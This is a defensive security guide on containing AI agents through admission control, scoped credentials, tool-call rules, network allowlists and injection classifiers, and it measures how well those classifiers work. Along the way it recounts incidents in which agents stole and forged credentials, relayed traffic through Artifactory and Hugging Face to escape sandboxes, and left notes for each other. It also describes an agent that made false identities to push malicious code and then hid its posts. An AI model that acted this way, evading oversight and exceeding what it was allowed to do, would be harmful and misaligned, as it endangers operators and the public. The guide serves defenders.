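Exemptions could also have undermined the ban, because some storage drivers need privileged containers. Domino Data Lab's *Kubernetes pod security* lists Amazon's disk driver among its exceptions for this reason, and course notes from the University of Tartu recommend the privileged level for system and storage namespaces. The driver's account at Hugging Face could create pods in any namespace, so the agents could have chosen an exempt one. To prevent this, an operator has to exempt only the driver's own pods and remove the driver's right to create others,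 as Hatagale also recommends.

Hugging Face listed stricter admission controls among its repairs on 16 July but didn't describe the new rules. Hugging Face also cut off all pods from the metadata service, according to Delinea. That repair may matter more, since the agents had used the service to get the node's identity, and then used that identity to get the driver's tokens.

### Ways around the check

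Admission control checks a request when someone makes it, and doesn't monitor what the workload does afterwards. The worker pod that the agents first entered was a legitimate part of Hugging Face's service and would have passed any sensible check. So would the containers in which OpenAI ran its agents, because OpenAI started them on purpose. CNCF's article is about extending policy to workloads already running. An operator can also make admission checks more frequent by running each task as a separate, isolated job, as InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes. Each task then needs a new request, so if the operator withdraws an approval, the change takes effect at the next task.

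Some containers start without any request to the API server. Anyone with root on a node can start one directly, and so can a program with access to the local socket where the container software receives commands. Sysdig recorded an attacking AI agent using such a socket to start a privileged container. The ban on host mounts helps prevent this, because the socket is a file on the host and a pod can't normally reach it without a mount.

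Agents on employees' laptops don't go through the cluster. Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, notes that such an agent typically inherits everything its user can access, often including files, the network and credentials in memory.

An intruder may also be able to change the rules. Someone who can edit a namespace's labels can lower its security level, and a cluster administrator can delete any policy. When the agents started a pod with host access in another cluster in the early hours of 12 July, they already had administrator rights on several clusters. If that cluster had banned such pods, the agents might have needed only one more command to get around the ban. Datadog Security Labs also warns that if an external checker runs inside the cluster, an intruder who controls its node can disrupt it or modify its rules. With root on eleven nodes, the agents would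 have had a fair chance of finding such a checker on one of them.

Operators should therefore let very few accounts edit namespace labels, policies or checker settings, and should raise an alarm at every change. They should also be careful with emergency overrides. ImagePolicyWebhook lets a sender attach a note to a request, such as a ticket number for an exception, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, nothing in Kubernetes validates these notes. If the checker accepts them without looking up the ticket, an agent that can create pods can exempt its own pods from the check.

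### From warnings to enforcement

Many clusters already run workloads that break these rules, so enforcing them suddenly can cause an outage. The outage may be delayed, because the built-in check doesn't affect running pods. Even after a crash, a container usually restarts inside its existing pod, without a new check. But when someone deletes a pod that breaks the rules, or it has to move to another node, Kubernetes tries to create a replacement and the API server rejects it.

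The training company KodeKloud recommends running new policies in log-only mode for at least a week. The administrator then reviews the violations with the workloads' owners, fixes or exempts legitimate workloads, and starts enforcing the policies. A week is too short to catch monthly jobs. Namespaces created for agents have no existing workloads to break, so the administrator can enforce the policies there from the first day.

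The built-in check can also let a request through and return a warning to the sender, which shows developers what they need to change before the rule takes effect. During an attack, however, the warning goes to the intruder, and defenders learn of the violation only if they monitor the log. A namespace can combine modes, for example by enforcing the baseline level while warning about anything that would fail the restricted level.

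### Registers of agents and tool servers

Kubernetes can check the container an agent runs in, but an agent can gain new abilities without starting another container. It can connect to a tool server (a program that offers tools to agents over a network) or load a skill (a package of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work).

An operator can extend admission control to agents, tool servers and skills by keeping a register of approved ones. Each entry should give the owner, the exact version, the approved role, and the tools and accounts that go with that role. The register controls admission only if the harness, or a gateway between the agents and the tool servers, refuses anything without a matching entry. An entry can also record how much independence an agent has earned. InfoQ's article describes a four-phase scheme that begins with shadow mode, in which an agent's decisions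 have no effect, and ends with autonomous operation.

Some public catalogues already publish security audits of what they list. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *implementing-pod-security-admission-controller* (2026), for example, covers a skill that helps administrators set up the pod security rules described above. The audit, dated 16 March 2026, passed the skill with a risk level of "safe" and found no prompt injection, disguised code or attempt to stay on a machine after the task. It noted that one script runs commands that manage a cluster's security settings and guards against extra commands being inserted through its inputs. Another script uses the user's tokens to connect to addresses that the user supplies.

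That rating describes the package, not the job an agent will do with it. A skill that manages a cluster's security settings might suit an administrator's supervised assistant, but an agent that summarises documents doesn't need it and could do serious damage with it. The operator therefore has to approve each skill for a role, even if it has passed a public audit.

The approval should also identify the audited files by their hashes, because the author may change the skill later. Hashes don't work for a remote tool server, because its owner can change what it does without sending the operator new files. For those servers, the operator has to rely on knowing who runs them, repeating the tests, and limiting what agents can send to them.

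## Limiting an agent's credentials, actions and network access

An agent that passed every initial check can still misuse whatever its operator connects it to. Before setting limits, the operator needs to list what the agent can read, what it can change and where it can send data.

The inventory should record everything a permission allows, including uses nobody expects. For example, the shared credential that OpenAI's agents used to download software from Artifactory also let them write files there. On 12 May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. OpenAI reports that other agents began finding such notes the next day, and that the notes grew into the first message board. Someone could have seen that the agents had a way to communicate if they had listed Artifactory as a place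 where every agent could write, and not just as a source of packages.

### What an agent can read, change and send

The table shows part of an inventory for an imaginary agent that answers customers' emails for an online shop.

| Connection | Can read | Can change | Can send data to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | Messages from anyone | Files and deletes messages | Any email address |
| Order database | Every customer's address and orders | Issues refunds | Nowhere directly |
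| Web browser | Any public page | Submits forms on other people's sites | Any website |
| Package service | Software packages | Files that other agents can read | Other agents, and any site the service can reach |
| Its own machine | Files and stored keys | Its own files | Any system those keys open |

The types of access in the first three rows are far more dangerous in combination. Outsiders can write to the mailbox, the database holds private data, and the browser can send data anywhere. An attacker can therefore email the shop with instructions for the agent to look up other customers and open a page on the attacker's server, with the customers' details in the web address. The attacker can then read those details in the server's log. In 2025, Willison named this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

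Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The shop's agent could probably do without a browser, or it could look up only the orders of the customer it is answering. Splitting the work between two agents helps less than it seems to, because the agent that reads the mail may pass the attacker's instruction to the one with the database. Preventing that requires rules based on where data came from, which a later section covers.

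Avoiding the trifecta only protects against data theft by an outsider. An injected instruction can still make an agent refund the attacker's order without sending any data out, and an agent can overreach without any injected instruction.

Routes out can also be hard to recognise. One of OpenAI's agents used a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. The agent got the service's browser to run a script that queried Hugging Face with a stolen credential and wrote the response into the page. It then read the response, which contained cloud storage credentials, from the screenshot. An operator who listed that service as a way to view web pages would have missed that it could also send requests for the agent.

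### Scope and lifetime of credentials

A credential's scope is the set of operations it permits, and its lifetime is how long it works. When the shop's agent opens a customer's email, the shop could issue the agent a 15-minute token that permits only reading that customer's orders. Anyone who stole the token could read only those orders until it expired.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that narrowly scoped credentials limit what an agent can do. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the temporary credentials of a worker's node from the worker. The agent could use them to read the descriptions of that node and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. Agents running on the research model got further with the same kind of credential because they used it to request tokens for a storage driver with much broader rights. An operator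 judging a credential's scope therefore has to include every other credential its holder can obtain with it.

Short lifetimes help most once a credential has left the system it was meant for. The agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. If each had expired an hour after its owner created it, all 14 would probably have been useless by the time the agents found them. The agents also shared a stolen production credential on the message board, and an agent in a separate test run later used it.

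Tokens that last a day give attackers this fast too much time. Delinea says the agents obtained 24-hour tokens and needed just over half that time to spread from one worker to several clusters. Even very short-lived tokens do little against an intruder who still controls the workload, since the intruder can request new ones just as the workload does.

Some credentials at Hugging Face didn't expire. The workers' settings included a fixed password for an internal database. The system often supplies passwords to programs as text settings when they start, so anyone who can read a program's settings can read those passwords.

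The cloud provider's metadata service exposes credentials in a similar way. It typically responds to requests from any program on the machine, so every pod on a shared node can get the node's identity. The operator can block pods from the service, as Hugging Face has since done, and also give each workload its own identity with only the rights it needs.

### Keeping keys away from the agent

An agent can't leak a key it never receives. Its harness can send requests to a separate service, which adds the key and forwards them. An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the service, but can't take the key and use it elsewhere. The service should restrict which requests it accepts, because otherwise the agent can do everything the key permits.

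This separation is most important for signing keys, which systems use to issue tokens. Anyone with a copy of the key can make new tokens, so short token lifetimes give no protection. On 12 July an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The agents also stole the key that signs administrator tokens for OpenAI's Artifactory. On 19 July agents running on a different model found stolen signing material in a part of Artifactory that anyone in the environment could read, and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI notes that these agents didn't need to keep a hidden program on the system, because they could make a new credential at any time.

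A signing service can hold such a key and return only signed tokens. An intruder could still request tokens, but only until responders cut off access.

Moving keys to a central service makes that service the most valuable target. During the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, agents obtained tokens for the company's secrets-management service and for the service that controls its cloud accounts. A central service helps only if each workload can reach only its own keys.

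### 136 keys in one object

Hugging Face stored 136 keys without that division, in a single Kubernetes Secret. Kubernetes grants access to a Secret as a whole, so an account that needs one key can read all the others. Delinea's diagram of the intrusion traces a key for signing identity tokens to that Secret, along with the private-network key and the credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters.

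Hugging Face also protected its code repositories with network restrictions. The agents used a stolen key to the company's private network to enrol an outside machine, the container they had taken over on Modal. This let them bypass the restrictions and copy protected data. A private network should admit only devices the company has approved, so that a stolen key isn't enough to join. A company can also catch the theft by watching for credentials used from unexpected places, which a later section covers.

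The agents did even more damage with the access tool's credential, which belonged to a shared connector between the tool and the clusters. According to OpenAI, they read the credential with a worker's service-account token, used it to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations, and obtained administrator-equivalent access to a connected cluster. A program that processes uploaded datasets does not need to read a credential with administrator rights on any cluster.

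The fix is to give each workload its own Secret containing only the keys it uses. If a worker needed three of the 136 keys, the same theft would have given the agents only those three. Each cluster also gets its own connector credential, and the connector acts with the rights of the person making the request instead of as administrator for everyone. The operator then has many more credentials to issue and replace. Companies end up sharing credentials to avoid this work, so it has to be automated.

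### Rules on tool calls

A credential can limit an agent to issuing refunds, but it usually can't block absurd refunds while allowing justified ones. To do that, the operator needs rules on individual tool calls. The harness, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, compares each call's inputs with the rules before carrying it out.

For the shop's agent, one rule might require that the order belong to the customer the agent is answering and that the refund not exceed the price paid. The rule applies whatever reason the model gives, so an attacker can't get a larger refund by persuading the model. A system prompt instruction to refuse excessive refunds is weaker, because other text the model reads can outweigh it.

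The gateway must get the facts it checks from a source the agent can't alter. If the model supplies both the customer number and the order number, an injected instruction can make it supply a matching pair. The gateway should take the customer's identity from the shop's login system and do its own lookup of the order.

Rules like this need tools with a few well-defined inputs. It is easy to check a tool that looks up one order by its number, but hard to check one that runs any database query. A command line is harder still, since its input can be any program and a rule for it has to work on the text, as a string filter does. Operators should replace general tools with narrow ones where they can. Coding agents need a command line, so for them operators have to rely mainly on the limits around the container, its credentials and its network.

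### Acting with the user's own rights

Many agents serve several people through one account with broad access. If a company's search agent can read every document, a junior employee can get the directors' salaries from it unless the model refuses. To avoid this, the agent can use a token issued for the employee who made the request. The document store then applies the same permissions it would if the employee opened the file directly.

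An agent's rights should not exceed its user's and should usually be narrower, because a user can usually do much more than any single task requires. A finance director who wants a report summarised does not need to let the agent make payments. The agent's access token should therefore allow only what both the user's rights and the agent's approved role permit. For example, an agent asked to summarise the day's email would receive a token that lets it read the inbox but not send or forward anything. If an attacker planted a request to forward invoices in one of the emails, the forwarding would fail even if the model obeyed.

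This approach doesn't suit agents that work overnight or respond to events, because no user is present to lend them rights. They need their own accounts, and the operator should limit those accounts as carefully as those of an unsupervised new employee.

### Human approval and its limits

The harness can require a person's approval before the agent makes a payment, sends an email, publishes something, permanently deletes data or changes access rights. A payment can be hard to recover, and an email can't be recalled once someone has read it. The person should see the recipient, amount and attachments exactly as they appear in the tool call, because the agent's summary may omit the dangerous part. If nobody responds, the harness should block the call.

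Critics of requiring human approval argue that agents take too many actions for people to review. At ten seconds each, a single reviewer would have needed about 21 hours to check the 7,677 actions recorded in the Hugging Face attack on 11 July. After a few hundred harmless requests, a tired reviewer is likely to approve the next one without reading it, so the operator's record of approvals doesn't show that anyone checked the actions. Even careful reading can miss an attack, since many of the steps at Hugging Face were reads of a single file or credential that would have looked routine on their own.

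These are good arguments against asking a person to review every action, but weaker ones against asking about a few irreversible steps after fixed rules have handled the rest. If an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and the rules handle 995 of them, the reviewer has five to read and can take several minutes over each.

A second model can also do some of the reviewing. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't say how often it flags harmless calls, so it is unclear how many requests would still reach a person. A reviewer that checks only calls that need elevated permissions might also have missed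 the start of the message board, because the agents already had permission to write to Artifactory.

Approval works best as a last check on rare steps. If staff are approving hundreds of calls a day, the operator should narrow the agent's tools and permissions instead of asking staff to concentrate harder.

### Harm without an escape

In a July 2026 case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agents could act outside the test environment without human approval, and no network rule stopped them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with the developers' misuse filters off and with open internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of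 the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Each agent ran in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out or attack those systems. They attempted harm only through the internet access that AISI had given them.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to people through a file-transfer service and planted instructions where they expected other AI systems to read them. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with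 instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Narrow credentials would have done little here, because the agent created accounts for itself on a public site. An operator who wants to prevent that has to control which sites the agent can reach and whether it can submit anything to them.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. These rates are rough, since most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also went beyond the task in some correctly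 configured runs.

AISI found no real-world harm, partly because a maintainer refused the malicious code despite the pressure. This gives some support to requiring human approval, but maintainers of public projects expect strangers to send them bad code, while an employee reviewing a request from the company's own agent has much less reason to be suspicious. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance with no technical barrier as a backup. It is now building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and its staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

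### Refusing outbound access by default

Under such a policy, a workload can connect outside its environment only to destinations on an allowlist. A gateway or firewall outside the workload has to enforce the list, since an agent may take over the machine it runs on. On 9 July an agent at OpenAI gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent got out only by exploiting Artifactory, which it was allowed to contact.

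OpenAI now puts high-risk workloads behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, so that if one fails, the other still blocks outgoing connections. It has also added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. During the break-in on 19 July, agents that had gained cluster administrator rights created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. Rules against outgoing connections can't prevent that, so the operator also has to control who can open inbound routes.

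Refusal by default still leaves the permitted destinations, and attackers or agents have turned several of these into ways out.

### A package service that could reach the internet

On 26 May agents at OpenAI used a flaw in Artifactory to make it send requests to addresses of their choice, a technique called server-side request forgery. OpenAI's firewall could block the agents' own connections, but these requests came from the Artifactory server, which needed outside access. In July the agents found another flaw that let them do the same thing.

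OpenAI also let agents use a web cache for tasks that needed browsing, and on 26 May agents got around its restrictions too. They found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials and used one to set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service that forwarded requests to other sites. Within about a minute of the program's first successful response, agents were using it to search Google. Any site where users can run their own programs can become a relay like this, so allowing agents to reach such a site may give them access to the whole internet.

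OpenAI first responded on 20 July by blocking all outbound access from these workloads. It then removed Artifactory from the environment. Under its new rules, high-risk workloads may not access the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service for the few workflows that need it.

Operators that can't give up a package service can separate downloading packages from serving them to agents. A job that no agent can influence downloads approved packages and copies them to a store. The agents read from that store, which has no route to the outside. If they also can't write to it, they can't use it to leave messages for each other. But an agent that needs an unusual package has to wait until someone adds it.

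### A trusted domain that had expired

A destination on an allowlist can change owners. In September 2025 the security company Noma published an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. An attacker could hide instructions in a web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When Agentforce later processed the enquiry, it treated the instructions as part of its work and could disclose customer records (The Hacker News, 2025).

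Salesforce's list of trusted domains should have kept those records from leaving, but one domain on the list had expired and anyone could buy it, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. The researchers bought it for about five dollars, according to updategamers.netlify.app (2025), which gave them a destination on the trusted list.

Salesforce recovered the domain and now blocks its agents from sending output to any address not on a trusted list. This check would fail in the same way if another domain on the list expired. Each entry therefore needs an owner inside the company, and should be removed on a set date unless that owner renews it. Where possible, the operator should also limit what the agent can send to each destination, so that an attacker who buys a listed domain receives little of value.

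### An allowlist that didn't cover local files

Hugging Face's workers read datasets with software that had an address allowlist. The list was meant to stop an uploaded dataset from making a worker contact internal services or the cloud's metadata service. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the allowlist blocked every attempt to fetch data from outside Hugging Face's platform.

The agents' first successful dataset pointed to files on the worker's own disk. The worker didn't have to fetch anything from an address, so the allowlist didn't apply. When asked for the first rows of the dataset, the worker returned the contents of those files. No rule on outgoing connections would have blocked that reply, because the worker is meant to answer such requests. A better defence is to process each dataset in a separate container that holds no credentials, so that the files it can read contain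 nothing worth stealing.

A network rule blocking pods from the metadata service would have kept the agents from getting the node's credentials there. Forkast's conclusion that network defences were irrelevant to the attack is fair for the initial entry but too strong for what followed.

Their control of the workers was harder to block. A script on each compromised worker fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded the results to the same place. A list of permitted domains would have helped little, because a dataset worker presumably has to reach Hugging Face. A finer rule that let workers download datasets but not upload to public ones could have blocked the results, but the commands would still have arrived.

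### Anthropic disconnects its tests

In October 2026, Anthropic decided to cut internet access for all its evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). The decision followed a review of cases in which its Claude models had acted in unintended ways, both in tests and in the company's own work.

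Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal effects and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September.

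The cases show that limiting an agent to reading the web is hard. Submitting a form on a public page can change something at the organisation that runs it. A shortened link redirects to another address, so a fetch tool that enforces an allowlist has to check every address in the redirect chain. An operator could add these checks one by one, but an agent that keeps looking for gaps may find the next gap before the operator does. Cutting the agent's connection to the web is more reliable, provided that the tests don't leave an indirect route open, like the one through Artifactory.

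Cutting off internet access also makes the tests less realistic, and a model tested offline may appear less dangerous than it is. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Testers can recover some realism with saved copies of websites and simulated services. Most companies that use agents for real work can't disconnect them completely, but they can give each role a short allowlist and keep agents that handle private data off the open web.

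Cutting off an agent's network access can lead it to look for a way around the restriction if its task still depends on something online. On 8 May an agent in training at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It spent a long time looking for another way and tried to exploit Artifactory to get online. That attempt failed, but agents with similar tasks managed to get online before the end of the month. An operator that cuts network access should check that every task can be completed without it, and give the agent an accepted way to report that something is missing.

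## What filters on text strings catch and miss

Limits on credentials and destinations do not check what an agent's messages contain. An agent that is allowed to email customers can still send one customer's address to another. Operators therefore also use string filters, which check the text itself by matching patterns or using a trained classifier.

### What each filter reads

A secret scanner searches text for passwords, keys and tokens. Many services give their keys a fixed prefix and length, so a short pattern can find most of them in plain text. Operators can run these scanners on stored code and data, on logs, and on text before it reaches a model. Hugging Face runs one called TruffleHog on its users' repositories. It separates verified keys, which still work, from unverified ones, so a leaked key should show up as unverified once its owner has replaced it. Scanning hasn't removed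 every leaked key, though, since the agents found credentials in a public dataset.

Similar patterns find personal data with a fixed structure, such as phone numbers and bank card numbers. Card issuers calculate the last digit of a card number from the others, so a scanner can rule out about nine in ten random digit strings of the right length. Names and home addresses have no fixed structure, so finding them takes a classifier, which makes more mistakes.

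A list of blocked words or commands belongs in the harness, which compares each tool call with the list before carrying it out. This can block a well-known command that erases a disk, but the check doesn't cover what a program does after a tool call starts it.

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of prompt injection. It scores each tool result before the agent's model reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the harness either drops the text or stops the task and asks a person. Most of these classifiers score the text alone, without the user's request as context.

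A scanner at the network gateway can search outgoing emails, uploads and web requests for secrets and personal data. Most web traffic is encrypted, so either the gateway has to decrypt it first or the agent's harness has to scan each message before sending it.

All these filters need little computing power, and an operator can add them without changing the model or the agent. Wang and colleagues found that defences acting on text were efficient, while some that control an agent's actions used up to three times as much computation as the baseline. Filters work best against accidents, because a developer who pastes a key into a prompt isn't trying to hide it. They also stop attackers who copy a well-known injection from the internet.

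### How often injection classifiers are right

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more injections but also blocks more harmless text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a filter that blocks text. False alarms interrupt legitimate work and reduce people's trust in the filter, so the useful measure is how many injections it catches when false alarms are rare.

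*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports results for two classifiers that show how bad the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms can be. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 4.2% of harmless texts but caught only 8% of the injections planted in material for an agent to read. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts, which makes it unusable.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers on the kind of text that tools return to agents. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to get results known to be harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in the same environments, replayed the calls and counted every result that changed as an injection.

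The table shows six of the classifiers. The false alarms are for AgentDojo at each classifier's default threshold. The shares of injections caught are at a different threshold, which Liu set for each classifier so that it flagged 1% of harmless results.

| Classifier | Harmless results flagged | Harmless tasks stopped | Injections caught in AgentDojo | Injections caught in τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
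| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The harmless results that PIGuard flagged included a message confirming a password change, which received the highest possible score. One flagged result can stop a task, so the risk of a wrongful stop grows with the number of results the agent reads. AgentDojo's tasks involve only three or four results on average. An agent that reads 100 results has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm even if the filter wrongly flags only 1% of them, assuming the errors are independent.

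A filter's success on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its success on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in a third benchmark, BIPIA, at the same 1% false-alarm rate, but it had been trained on 1,116 texts from BIPIA. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught those attacks slightly less often than the nine new ones (52.1% against 55.8%), so training on an attack's wording didn't help once the surrounding text changed. Horizon-Labs came first on both sets of agent tasks. Its developers used five public datasets of planted injections. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in them, but they did contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

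Long documents cause further problems. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on tasks such as reviewing papers, screening résumés and summarising emails. In those three tasks, two detectors flagged almost everything and two flagged almost nothing. Prompt Guard 2, which made almost no false alarms in Liu's tests, missed no injections in these tasks but wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless inputs for résumé screening and 95% of those for email summaries. Length may explain part of the difference. Liu ran Prompt Guard 2 on long texts in segments and used the highest segment score for the whole text. With a 0.5% chance of error per segment, a harmless document of 100 segments would have a 39% chance of being flagged.

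An operator can also ask a general-purpose model whether a text contains an injection. Liu gave two such models the user's request along with the tool result, and they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in agent tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than the best small classifiers caught. The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fomin tried four versions, which caught from 11% of planted injections (with 1.4% false alarms) to 93% (with 18.9% false alarms).

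Liu considers the detection rates upper bounds because the attacks were fixed in advance. In tests such as those by Nasr and colleagues, which Liu cites, people who tailored their attacks to each defence defeated many defences that stop fixed attacks.

Before buying or installing a classifier, operators should replay their agent's own tool results through it. This makes the false-alarm rate easy to measure, and that rate was fairly consistent across Liu's two sets of agent tasks. A vendor's detection rate on a public benchmark is much less informative, particularly if the vendor won't disclose the training data.

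### Why content is weak evidence

Better training can't remove all of a filter's errors, because the text often doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose an online shop's AI agent reads an email asking it to forward an invoice to an outside address. The request is legitimate if it comes from the shop's owner and the address belongs to the accountant, but the same words from a stranger could be an attack. A filter that receives only the words can't distinguish the two cases.

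Harmless text can also look much more dangerous than an attack. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false alarms on 5.7% of legitimate documents, mostly on material such as technical documentation describing system commands. Individual words can also trigger false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false-alarm rate of a filter called Granite rose from 1.77% on harmless prompts with one word typical of attacks to 10.62% on those with three. Two other filters flagged none of these prompts, so training can reduce this error. Safety filters on commercial models later made a similar mistake when they flagged requests from Hugging Face's investigators, who needed help studying attack code.

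But an attack may contain nothing suspicious. Some of BIPIA's injections ask the agent to do an unrelated but harmless job. Apart from PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA, no approach that Liu tested caught more than 39% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. Missing them matters even though the job is harmless, because it means that an outsider can direct the agent with an ordinary-looking request.

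Labelling a text's origin can reduce a filter's false alarms. One classifier, Sheltron, accepts a label for the kind of text it is given. When Liu labelled τ-bench's harmless results as tool results instead of "other", the share Sheltron wrongly flagged fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. But the label didn't make Sheltron a reliable detector. On AgentDojo, at a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 20.1% of injections with the specific label and 30.3% with the generic one.

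The same information can also take many forms. A person can write a card number in words, translate a customer's complaint into another language or summarise a secret plan without repeating a sentence of it. Software can compress a file or turn it into an image. One of OpenAI's agents read stolen cloud credentials from a screenshot of a web page, where a text scanner would have missed them. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 27 dealt with instructions hidden from people or filters, including by encoding.

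### Secrets that were in the logs all along

Encoding can hide most secrets from a scan, as Hugging Face found after an intrusion. The company scanned its records of the agents' activity to find out which secrets they had taken. According to noze, a plain scan found only about 25% of the secrets the company eventually recovered, because the agents had split up and compressed much of the data and scrambled it with a key. The investigators found the rest after reversing these steps.

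Hatagale reports that most of these were identity tokens and Hugging Face platform tokens. Such tokens usually have a recognisable format that a secret scanner can easily find in plain text. The scan therefore missed most of them because of the encoding, and a longer list of patterns wouldn't have helped. The true share could be lower than 25%, since the count excludes secrets in data that the investigators failed to decode.

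According to Hatagale, the agents had leaked the scrambling key in their own logs, and the investigators had time to find it and work out the method. A gateway filtering text during an attack has to decide within a fraction of a second. It can usefully undo common encodings before it scans, but it can't undo scrambling without the key. It could block anything it can't read, but a text scanner also can't read compressed packages, images or encrypted files, which many agents need to send or receive.

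An undercount like this can also leave the intruder with working keys, because responders may replace only the keys that the first scan finds. It is safer to replace every key the intruder could have read, whether or not it appears in the logs.

### One million texts a day

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents process one million texts a day, of which 10 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Each day it raises 9 or 10 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 530 is real. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes 167 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people.

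For half the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag fewer than one harmless text in 100,000. Published tests are far too small to establish such a rate. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results. By the 3/n rule for tests with no false alarms, its actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 0.9%, which would mean almost 9,000 false alarms a day at this company. On τ-bench, its false-alarm rate was 0.7%.

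Adding a second signal can reduce alarms much more than slightly improving the filter. The company might check whether the agent, after reading the flagged text, tries to contact a destination it has never used. Suppose this happens after 90% of malicious texts and 1% of harmless ones, and that the signal is independent of the filter. The table shows how the number of alarms changes if the company raises an alarm only when both signals are present, or when either is.

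| Alarm raised by | Malicious texts caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter alone | 9.5 | About 5,000 | 1 in 530 |
| Both signals together | 8.6 | About 50 | 1 in 7 |
| Either signal | 9.95 | About 15,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

Requiring both signals cuts the checking to about two hours a day but misses roughly one more attack every day. That is worthwhile if the alternative is 5,000 alarms that nobody reads. It also means that an attack the filter can't read never raises an alarm, whatever the agent does next. Some events, such as a token request from a machine that normally never makes one, should therefore raise an alarm by themselves.

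Assuming that the two signals are independent is optimistic, because one harmless task can trigger both. When an agent reads the installation guide for a new program, the commands in the guide may set off the filter, and the agent may then contact a new site to download the program. If the second signal follows 10% of the wrongly flagged texts instead of 1%, the company gets 500 false alarms a day. The company has to measure how often the signals coincide in its own records, because multiplying the two published error rates would give far too low a figure.

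### Filters as one layer

Defenders of filters argue that nobody should expect a filter to stop every attack alone, and Liu also recommends combining classifiers with defences that control what the agent can do. This is a fair point, since a cheap filter that stops careless attacks leaves fewer for the other controls to handle. But combining controls helps only if they don't fail for the same reasons. A second text classifier adds little protection against encoded data or a harmless-looking request, because both classifiers are likely to miss it. A narrow credential or an allowlist of destinations still works in those cases.

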